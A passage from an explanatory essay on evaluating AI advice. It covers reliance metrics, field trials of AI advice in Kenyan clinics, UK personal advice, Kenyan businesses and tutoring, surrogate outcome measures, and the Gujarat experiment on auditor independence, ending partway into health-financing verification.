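Suppose a farmer plans to put 60 kg of fertiliser on a field, the assistant recommends 40 kg, and the farmer uses 45 kg. The weight of advice is (45 − 60) ÷ (40 − 60), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the farmer ignored the advice, and 1 means the farmer followed it fully. The measure doesn't depend on whether the advice was right. If 40 kg was the right amount, the farmer's error fell from 20 kg to 5 kg, but if 60 kg was right, the error rose from zero to 15 kg. The formula is also undefined when the first answer and the advice are the same, because it then divides by zero.

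For choices between options, two measures separate good reliance from bad:

- relative AI reliance = people who switch to the right answer ÷ people who were wrong at first and received correct advice
- relative self-reliance = people who keep the right answer ÷ people who were right at first and received wrong advice

In the made-up example below, two groups of 100 people decide whether to see a doctor today. They answer once alone and again after getting the advice, and nobody who already agrees with the advice changes their mind.

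| First answer and advice | People in each group | Right afterwards, group A | Right afterwards, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right | 40 | 36 | 24 |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 20 | 18 | 6 |
| Both right | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 60 |

In group A, relative AI reliance is 36 ÷ 40 and relative self-reliance is 18 ÷ 20, so both are 90%. In group B they are 60% and 30%. In each group, 78 people end up with the answer the assistant recommended, so a company that measured only acceptance would report 78% for both. But group A makes 84 right decisions and group B makes 60. The assistant alone is right 70 times, so group A does better than the assistant alone, while group B would make more right decisions by always following it.

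Accepting all of the assistant's advice can be sensible when the advice is nearly always right and the user can't tell when it's wrong. Relative self-reliance will then be low, but few people will be affected. Reports should therefore always give the two percentages with the number of people each is based on.

Bean and colleagues did not ask participants for an answer before they used the AI, so neither measure can be calculated from the trial. In 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided, saw the advice and then decided again. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) also recorded people's confidence before and after they read a model's analysis of a medical exam question.

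People may change their minds simply because they have thought about the problem twice. One way to account for this is to give a comparison group a second attempt with another source. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a trial in which people diagnose a case unaided and then try again with either a DeepSeek model or a search engine.

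Wrong advice is rare with a good model, so researchers sometimes have to add it deliberately. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 decisions about skin conditions before and after seeing a model's answer. They did not know in advance that some of the answers or citations were wrong. As the title indicates, the doctors became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have, which an accuracy figure alone would not have shown.

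It is still unclear how to get people to rely on AI advice appropriately. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, measures such as explaining the AI's advice made reliance more appropriate in seven cases and less appropriate in five, and had no clear effect in six.

### When more informative advice leads to worse decisions

Reliance measures compare a decision with the advice, but advice can also change what else people look up. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, analyse this with a mathematical model of someone who can gather more information before acting:

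1. The person starts with a probability for each possible state of the world.
2. The AI's advice changes those probabilities, and the person updates them correctly.
3. The person decides how much more information to gather, such as a test or a second opinion. Information costs more the more it reduces uncertainty.
4. The person chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

The person tries to maximise the payoff minus the effort of gathering information. Chen and colleagues judge the decision by the payoff alone, because an outsider usually can't observe the effort, and other people may depend on the result.

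In their main example, a clinician decides whether to treat a patient. Not treating always has a payoff of 0.

| Patient's state | Probability | Payoff from treating |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Without AI, the clinician orders tests, mainly because missing a severe case would be harmful. The tests also identify some of the mild patients, who benefit from treatment too. The average payoff is 0.364 before subtracting 0.244 for the tests, and 0.120 after.

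Now suppose an AI identifies every severe case without error. The clinician treats those patients, for an average payoff of 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. For everyone else, the possible gain from treating a mild case no longer justifies the cost of testing, so the clinician neither tests nor treats them. The average payoff falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300, even though the clinician follows the advice perfectly and an audit of its correctness would find no errors.

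The clinician isn't making a mistake either, because the net result rises from 0.120 to 0.300 when there are no tests to pay for. Whether the AI has done harm therefore depends on who pays for the tests and who lives with the result. The trade is good if the same person does both, but it may well not be if a clinician saves the effort and the mild patients go untreated.

Giving people more information can lower the average payoff before raising it. If the AI flags severe cases among a randomly chosen half of patients and gives no advice on the rest, the average payoff is 0.332, halfway between the two results above. If it flags severe cases among all patients, the payoff falls to 0.300. The payoff rises again if the AI also identifies the exact state of some randomly chosen patients. It exceeds the payoff without AI once the AI does this for about 21% of patients, and reaches 0.600 when it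 does so for all of them.

In this model, advice can never lower the average payoff when there are only two possible states, such as ill or healthy, whatever the actions and stakes, but with three states it can, as the example shows. When the task is to categorize a case and information has economists' standard cost based on entropy (a measure of uncertainty), advice also can't do harm if all categories matter equally or if there are only three. With four unequal categories it can, because it may draw people's attention away from serious categories to a routine one. In the paper's example, the loss is under 1%.

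The model assumes that people know exactly how reliable the advice is and consider whether each search is worth making. Real users do neither, and a frightening answer might lead them to search more. The paper proves that the effect can happen but gives no evidence of how often it does.

People may check chatbots less than other sources. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked the information, a lower rate than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. But only 30 had followed the advice, also a lower rate than for the other sources, so some may not have checked it because they didn't intend to act on it. The survey doesn't show whether chatbots made people search less.

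### Measuring reliance in a live product

A company that runs an assistant already has the advice in its logs, but usually not what the user would have done without it. It has to ask before the answer appears, because people who have read an answer tend to think they knew it all along. For a random sample of users, the procedure could be:

1. Before showing the answer, ask what the user would do now without it and how sure he or she is. Offer a few fixed options and "I don't know", or ask for a number if the question is about a dose.
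2. Keep that reply away from the model, which might otherwise go along with a wrong guess.
3. Show the answer as usual, then ask what the user now plans to do and whether he or she has checked or will check it elsewhere.
4. Ask again some days later what the user actually did.
5. Have experts mark the advice and both of the user's choices, after asking for any important facts missing from the conversation.

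People who first answer "I don't know" need a separate category, because they started with neither a right answer nor a wrong one. Many users will probably be in it, since people often ask for advice because they don't know the answer.

The first question may change the result by making people think harder or commit to an opinion. To measure this, the company could ask half of the sample all the questions and the other half all but the first. If the final decisions differ between the two halves, the reliance figures don't describe ordinary use. The company should also skip the first question whenever a message suggests an emergency, such as chest pain, because answering it would delay the advice.

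The symptom checker Symptomate already routinely records how urgent its advice is and what users say they intend to do afterwards. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 of its sessions from 2025. Intentions recorded after the advice are enough to calculate an acceptance rate, but they can't show whether someone who plans to stay at home was persuaded by the advice or had never intended to seek care.

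Measuring relative self-reliance takes a large sample, because a company can't ethically plant wrong advice in real conversations and has to rely on the mistakes the assistant already makes. If 4% of answers are wrong and half of the people who receive them were right at first, 1,000 completed surveys contain only 20 usable cases. If 12 of those 20 people keep their right answer, relative self-reliance is 60%, but the true figure could be from about 39% to 78%. Sampling more heavily from subjects where the assistant often makes mistakes would help, as long as the results are reweighted as described earlier.

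Chen and colleagues recommend that audits also record follow-up tests, searches and other checks. A company can log clicks on its own links, but it has to ask users whether they called a pharmacist. To find out whether its advice discourages such checks, it could randomly vary the answer, for instance by suggesting something specific to verify. It should then compare the final decisions as well as the checking, because more checking is useful only if the decisions improve.

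## Whether people are better off for the advice

A user who makes the right decision may still be no better off, because an illness might have cleared up anyway or the rains might fail. To find out whether advice helps, researchers need a comparison group. People who don't use the service make a poor comparison, because farmers who ask an AI about their crops are probably more motivated than average to begin with, and people who ask about symptoms are probably sicker.

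A randomised trial avoids this problem. If the groups are large enough, assigning people by lot makes them alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, such as motivation. The result is then:

- effect = average outcome of people offered the service − average outcome of people not offered it

Researchers should count each person in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they never open the app. Suppose 1,000 farmers are offered an app, and the 400 who use it harvest 10% more as a result. The average harvest across all 1,000 rises by only about 4%. But comparing only the 400 users with the control group would mix the app's effect with the advantage keener farmers already had.

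### AI advice to clinicians in Nairobi

The most thorough attempt to follow AI advice to an outcome comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. As the officer types, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can ignore the advice.

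*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors read patients' notes and looked for mistakes. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. Together these figures imply that officers made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 55% without it and 48% with it.

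The doctors could judge only what the officers had written down. An officer who asks about allergies in every visit, but starts to record the answer only when the software flags its absence, will appear to have improved. Errors in history-taking, where this is most likely, fell the most, by 32%. When GPT-4.1 rather than doctors marked the visits, the reductions were larger, at 19% for diagnostic errors and 22% for treatment errors. Penda also phoned patients afterwards. Of those whose officer had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

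*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial designed to measure patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who sees the AI's advice on one patient may remember it for the next.

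The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two doctors reviewed each reported event. None of them knew which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Odds are failures divided by non-failures, so a ratio below 1 favours the AI.

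### Why the two figures point in opposite directions

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the most likely reason is that the two groups' patients came from a different mix of clinics. Each clinic has only six or seven of the officers, so chance can easily put most of its patients in one group. The Kawangware clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, because their patients are sicker or live closer and come back more readily, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics.

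A made-up example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The AI reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but its overall failure rate is higher because most of its patients are in clinic B, where failures are more common. The trial's statistical model adjusts for differences between clinics and between officers. It also keeps a few busy officers from dominating the result, which may account for some of the reversal. The adjusted figure is a better guide than the raw total to whether the AI helps patients.

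Still, the interval runs from a 45% fall in the odds of failure to an 8% rise. Agweyu and colleagues translate this into between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, with a best estimate of five fewer. A large harm is unlikely, but the result is compatible with both a useful benefit and no benefit. The estimate favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

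The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That was ambitious because many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A fall from 2% to 1.6% would be worth having for a tool that costs four US cents per patient, but by the usual formula, detecting it reliably would take more than 50,000 patients. For modest differences in rare events such as deaths, Agweyu and colleagues put the number above 100,000.

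With so few failures, small losses of data also matter. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. These 90 patients were about 1% of the total, but nearly half the number who had a recorded failure.

### What changed in the clinics

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the AI group's notes higher. The AI group's odds of a better rating were 1.74 times the control group's for the diagnosis and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. Part of the difference may again be due to better writing, because officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record. The researchers found little improvement in the specific decisions they checked. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group received correct treatment with or without antibiotics, compared with 46% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Median patient satisfaction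 was 4.0 out of 5 in both groups.

Spending on antibiotics did fall, by about 15 cents per patient, more than the language model cost. The researchers looked for this saving only after the trial, so it needs confirming.

The effect on patients may have been weak partly because officers often didn't do what the alerts recommended. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's decision whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

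The trial therefore estimates the effect of giving officers the tool, not the effect the advice would have if they always followed it. A clinic needs that estimate to decide whether to buy the tool, but a developer deciding whether to work on the model or on the alerts needs to know where the benefit was lost. The low rate of full compliance suggests that it was lost at the alerts.

Penda may also have been a hard place to show an improvement. It already audits its officers' work, and an earlier system of automated reminders had helped raise compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A clinic with lower standards might gain more, or its staff might ignore more of the alerts.

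### Personal advice and well-being

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 adults roughly representative of the UK population. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice.

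In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had offered them about two suggestions for every five exchanges, and trying a new recipe or running route may be easy. Some people in both groups may also have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped they would. Without the control group, the trial would have been reported as showing that three in four people follow AI advice, similar to the 70% in the survey of FarmerChat users. The comparison shows that most people say they followed advice even after a chat about hobbies.

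Some services can observe directly whether people use the advice. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, studied an AI tutor that comments on students' failed programs in a large course at Berkeley. A language model compared each program with the student's next attempt, so the study didn't rely on students' memories. The model judged which sentences of the feedback had influenced the change and whether the student had applied them correctly. On the first assignment, 67% of the original tutor's sentences had an influence, but students correctly applied only 26% of those. For a redesigned tutor a year later, the figures were 83% and 56%. Different students took the course in the two years, so the redesign may not explain the whole difference.

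Luettgau and colleagues combined ten well-being questionnaires into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04). Such scores usually have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) of about 1, so even a difference of 0.04 would be a tiny benefit.

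People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't, but the same pattern appeared in the control group, where it was if anything stronger. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to start feeling better. A company with data only on its own users might have reported the difference as proof that the advice works.

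Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it can show that advice did no more for well-being than small talk, but not whether either was better than not using AI. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), has the same limitation. In it, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI on five consecutive days, and their views of the AI changed mainly with repeated use, not with how much the AI knew about them. All three groups used an AI, so the study can't show what five days of thinking about relationships would have done without one.

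The participants in the UK trial were also volunteers from a paid survey panel, not people seeking help. Someone with an urgent problem might benefit more from good advice or be harmed more by bad advice.

### The harm grader in the UK trial

To protect participants, Luettgau and colleagues had a second model check every message before anyone saw it. They trained this model, a small version of Meta's Llama, on examples of advice that doctors, career coaches and relationship counsellors had rated from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful). It picked the exact level 70% of the time. It was right 96% of the time when it only had to separate levels 0 and 1 from levels 3 and 4, but that test left out the borderline cases at level 2.

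The filter replaced any message it flagged. After the trial, the researchers read the flagged messages and concluded that 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one. These are minimum figures, since nobody seems to have reviewed a sample of the messages the filter passed. Because of the filter, the well-being results apply to a more cautious product than the public ChatGPT of the time.

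### Business advice in Kenya

Revenue and profits are easier to measure than well-being. Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya in 2023 for *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They randomly assigned 322 owners to receive a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and gave the other 318 training guides from the International Labour Organization. They surveyed all the owners about revenue and profits three times before the adviser became available and four times afterwards, and 97% completed every survey.

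On average, the adviser had no clear effect. But owners whose businesses performed below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the AI, while those above the median may have done over 15% better. The loss among weaker businesses is well supported, with a p-value of 0.02 after correcting for testing several effects. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect.) The p-value for the gain among stronger businesses is 0.09, which is only suggestive. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers leave out this uncertainty and write that AI "boosted revenues and profits by 15%" among the stronger businesses.

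Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, so an audit of the answers would have found no difference between the two groups. Their results differed because of which suggestions they adopted. Weaker owners were more likely to adopt generic ones, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which cost them money without attracting enough customers. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. An internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

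The 10% loss is relative to owners who had an online training guide, not owners who had no help, so some of it could be a benefit of the guides that the AI group missed. Either way, an average near zero would have hidden a harm to the people such a service is usually meant for. Researchers found it because they had recorded each business's earlier performance.

David Holtz, who worked on the trial, says in Columbia Business School's *AI Widening Gap Between High and Low Performers* that there is some evidence that human coaches can help owners use the advice. Training may also help. Buteau's *AI Adoption Fails When Firms Cannot Map It to Work* describes a randomised trial in a start-up programme run by the business school INSEAD, in which some firms learned to look for uses of AI throughout their business. According to McAulay, these firms earned 1.9 times as much revenue as firms that had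 attended general business workshops. However, this result measures the value of the training rather than of AI advice, and the largest gains went to the most successful tenth of firms.

### Tutoring

Outcomes are easy to measure in school trials because researchers can take the AI away and set an exam. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial in a Turkish high school with nearly 1,000 pupils. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered about 50 classes and four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. Some pupils practised with books and notes, some with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some with a version that gave hints instead of answers.

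*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports on a smaller trial with a similar design, in which 75 students in a course on mathematical proof got an AI support system several weeks before 78 others.

| | Result while AI was available | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| School maths, ordinary chatbot | 48% more practice problems right | 17% worse |
| School maths, hints only | 127% more practice problems right | No difference |
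| University proof course | 2.56 points higher on homework | No clear difference (70.0 and 71.5) |

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the school figures relative to pupils who practised without AI. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" and so practised less themselves. The hints removed most of that harm but didn't raise test results above those of pupils without AI, despite much higher practice scores.

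Several later trials have found gains on tests taken without AI. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), from the company Handshake AI, reports the largest trial. In that trial, 2,383 people took a practice version of the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, had an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and then took a second version. Those with an AI tutor improved by 6.2 percentage points more than those without a tutor, or about one and a half to two questions out of 27. They improved by 0.6 points less than those with a human tutor, and the researchers could rule out a gap of more than 4 points. For the verbal questions alone, the evidence was too weak to show that the two kinds of tutor were equivalent.

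People without a tutor spent the hour watching videos unrelated to the exam, so the 6.2 points include whatever anyone would gain from an hour of revision. The Turkish comparison avoids this problem because the control group practised the same maths, and the comparison with human tutors avoids it too. But the second test came straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show how much the students remembered a month later.

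*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) has a fairer control group. Pupils in England preparing for GCSE science exams revised either with an AI tutor called Medly or by their usual methods. The Medly group scored 2.56 marks more, or 0.33 standard deviations, which would lift an average pupil to about the 63rd percentile. However, 33% of the control group and 28% of the Medly group did not take the final test. The true effect is larger than 0.33 if the pupils who dropped out of the control group were mostly the weaker ones, and smaller if they were mostly the stronger ones.

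In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test but didn't rate their own knowledge any higher. A survey of how much they thought they had learned would have missed the gain. But the students with access were more likely to break the rules during the first test, so some of the gain may not reflect learning.

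*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports an encouraging trial by Google and the education company Eedi with 165 British pupils. Human tutors checked each message from Google's LearnLM model before a pupil saw it. They approved 76% of messages with almost no changes, and pupils tutored this way did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor. The trial tested the model only with a tutor checking its messages, so a school that removed the tutor would need a new trial.

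Together, these trials suggest that AI tutoring can work, and that the results depend heavily on the tutor's design and the choice of control group. None of the gains was measured by counting the exercises pupils got right with the AI's help.

### When the model changes during a trial

Many of these trials tested models that were out of date before the results appeared. The Penda trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and a journal accepted the paper in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their result as a benchmark for its time.

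Researchers can freeze the model for the length of the trial, which gives a clear result, but that version may no longer be available when the trial ends. They can also let the developer keep updating the model. The trial then estimates the effect of having the service, updates included, which is usually what a government or clinic is buying. This comparison is valid as long as both groups run over the same period, but it can't show which version helped. Researchers should at least record which version each person used and when.

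Researchers sometimes have to change a model during a trial. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, had to retrain one of theirs partway through a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot with 81 people. In earlier tests, the chatbot's messages were preferred in about 65% of responses after a language model had reworded them. In the trial, neither the rewording nor an AI counselling feature had much effect on diet, mood or use of the chatbot.

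Penda revised AI Consult during the opening phase of its 2025 study, and the tool's effect grew afterwards. Managers had also begun encouraging officers to use it by then, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from the better software.

Adding a new model partway through causes a different problem. Northcutt and colleagues tested 13 AI tutors over two months, and new ones joined as companies released them. If students who signed up in August were more serious than those in June, the newer tutors would look better than they were. The solution is to compare each new tutor's students only with students randomly assigned to other groups after it joined.

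Results from studies of old models may also still apply to newer ones. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found no significant difference between the effects of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on learning, though GPT-4 is much better at reasoning. If students learn less because they don't do the exercises themselves, a more capable model won't necessarily fix that. But both models are old, and current ones differ from them far more than they differ from each other.

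### Keeping track of outcomes between trials

A company can't run a full trial of every version of a service that changes every month. Between trials, it can keep a hold-out group, a small random share of users who don't get a new feature for some months. If 5% of users normally have a bad outcome, a hold-out of 2,000 people among 100,000 would usually be enough to detect a change of about 1.4 percentage points. However, this estimates only the value of the new feature. Estimating the value of the whole service requires some people to go without it, and they can usually open another chatbot instead.

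When withholding the service is impossible or unfair, researchers can invite a randomly chosen group to use it. Suppose an invitation raises the share of farmers who use an app from 10% to 40%, and the invited group's harvests are 3% larger on average than those of the uninvited group. If the invitation has no other effect on harvests, the app raised harvests by about 10% (3% ÷ 0.3) among farmers who used it because they were invited.

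Both designs need data on outcomes. The simplest way to collect it is to message people some weeks later with a factual question, such as "Did you see a doctor about this again?" Penda's researchers kept phoning until they reached nearly everyone, whereas only 19% of the FarmerChat users 60 Decibels contacted took part. If only a fifth of people reply, those with bad results may be missing, so the company should phone a random sample of the people who didn't reply to check.

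With users' consent, a company can also link its data to records that others already keep, such as exam results, clinic visits or crop sales. This covers people who never answer messages and costs little per person. But clinic records count visits rather than measure health, so if an assistant wrongly tells people to stay at home, they will make fewer visits and may appear healthier. The company also needs the same records for the hold-out group, because neither messages nor records can show what the advice changed without a comparison.

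### Predicting a distant outcome from early ones

Even with good records, an exam may be a year away. A surrogate is an early measure that stands in for a later outcome. Four researchers, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang, proposed a way in 2019 to combine several surrogates into one prediction, called a surrogate index:

1. Take past data that include both the early measures and the later outcome, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the early measures and people's background.
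2. Run a short randomised experiment and record the same early measures.
3. Use the formula to predict each participant's later outcome.
4. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treated group's.

If S stands for the early measures, X for background and Y for the later outcome, then:

- predicted outcome, h(S, X) = average Y among past people with the same S and X
- estimated long-term effect = average h in the treated group − average h in the control group

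Apart from proper random assignment, this relies on two assumptions. The treatment's entire effect on the later outcome must show up in the early measures, and those measures must predict the outcome in the experiment as they did in the past data. Nobody can check either assumption from the short experiment alone.

The Turkish school trial shows what happens when they fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that among earlier pupils, who all practised without AI, every 10 extra points on practice problems went with 6 extra points on the exam. If the control group scores 40 in practice and the group with the ordinary chatbot scores 59, the index predicts that the chatbot group will score about 11 points higher on the exam. In the trial, the chatbot group did 17% worse than the control group. The chatbot had reduced how much pupils thought for themselves, which the practice score didn't measure,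 so a high practice score no longer predicted exam performance as it had for earlier pupils.

The Penda studies found better-rated notes but no proven fall in treatment failure. The trial's interval includes a substantial fall, so it would be premature to call the notes a misleading surrogate.

### Khan Academy's next-item correctness

The education non-profit Khan Academy uses an early measure that avoids the worst of this problem. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, explain how it evaluates Khanmigo, its AI tutor:

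- next-item correctness = next questions answered correctly without help ÷ all next questions attempted without help

The measure counts students who have used Khanmigo during an exercise and then try another question from the same exercise, in the same session, without help. The later question must be answered without help because otherwise a tutor could raise the score directly by giving away answers, which is how the chatbot in Turkey raised practice scores.

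Khan Academy tests most changes to its AI tutor in live experiments of one or two weeks, and ran more than 40 in five months. Telling the tutor how well a student had mastered the skills that an exercise builds on raised students' correctness on the next item by 2.7% (±2.5%). Switching one component from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 raised it by 3.4% (±3.4%), and giving the tutor a summary of the student's earlier attempts raised it by 3.4% (±3.8%). Udeshi and colleagues list this last change as significant, although its interval includes zero.

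The total reported gain over the five months is 10%, though some of that is probably luck, because picking winners from many tests favors lucky results.

The measure can also mislead when a new tutor changes which students are counted. Suppose 100 students use the old tutor, 80 of them try the next question alone, and 48 get it right, or 60%. With a new tutor, 20 of the weaker students get frustrated and give up. Now 60 try the question and 44 get it right, so the measure rises to 73% even though fewer students solve the problem. Reporting correct answers as a share of everyone who used the tutor would show the drop, from 48% to 44%.

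Khan Academy's main measures improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas, probably because the students who log on during holidays are the motivated ones. A team that launched a new model in December and compared it with November would have wrongly credited the model with that improvement, which is why the experiments run both versions at the same time.

Other indicators need watching when a tutor is changed, because students adapt to the change. When Khan Academy makes its tutor less likely to give away answers, students soon find new ways to get them, and some of the improvement disappears. In one experiment, a change reduced giveaways by 86% but also reduced cognitive engagement, a measure of how actively students think during the conversation, by 18%. Udeshi and colleagues suspect that engagement fell because students who no longer got the answer kept asking for it. These figures don't measure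 whether students learned more.

Next-item correctness is also a short-term measure. A student who can multiply two numbers five minutes after a hint may not be able to do it in June. Most of the experiments make this impossible to check because they randomise conversations rather than students, so the same student may get the old tutor on Monday and the new one on Tuesday. To learn how much of the 10% carries over to an exam, Khan Academy would have to keep a random group of students on an old version for a whole term and compare their results with everyone else's. If it did this every year or so, it could also work out how many exam marks a given rise in next-item correctness corresponds to, and notice when that relationship changes.

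## Who checks, and who pays the checker

Khan Academy tests its own tutor, and the physicians who reviewed Doctronic's renewals worked for Doctronic. Such results may be sound, but outsiders can't easily tell. An outside auditor doesn't necessarily help if the company chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat.

### The Gujarat experiment

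Since 1996, many factories in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but the full set of measurements cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably skipping some of them.

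Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform at 473 plants over two years. They left 240 plants in the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. A back-check is a repeat measurement by someone independent, and the auditors didn't know when one would happen.
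4. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system. For particles in chimney smoke, the old system's auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

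Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which face the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations.

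The researchers tested the four changes only as a package, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. Weaker evidence suggests that two of them helped. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors seem to have become more accurate at plants in the old system after a back-check there. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, because back-checks alone achieve little if a plant can still hire the most lenient auditor.

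Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues separately randomised extra government inspections. Their preliminary results, published in another report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), showed that raising inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year more than doubled the number of citations. Pollution fell by only 0.10 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. More checking doesn't guarantee better behaviour, especially if little happens to those who fail.

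Back-checks cost about $180 per plant a year, a little under a fifth of the auditor's fee, which is cheap for what the package achieved. But no audit reform helps with plants that submit no audit, and roughly 30% of plants in each group submitted none. Duflo and colleagues write that much of this went unpunished.

### Checking clinics' claims

In results-based health financing, a donor or government pays clinics a bonus for each service they provide, such as $5 for a delivery. Clinics can earn more by inventing patients, much as governments overstated vaccinations when Gavi paid for each extra child. Most programmes therefore send staff to compare a clinic's monthly claims with its registers. An independent organisation then repeats part of this work, a step called counter-verification.

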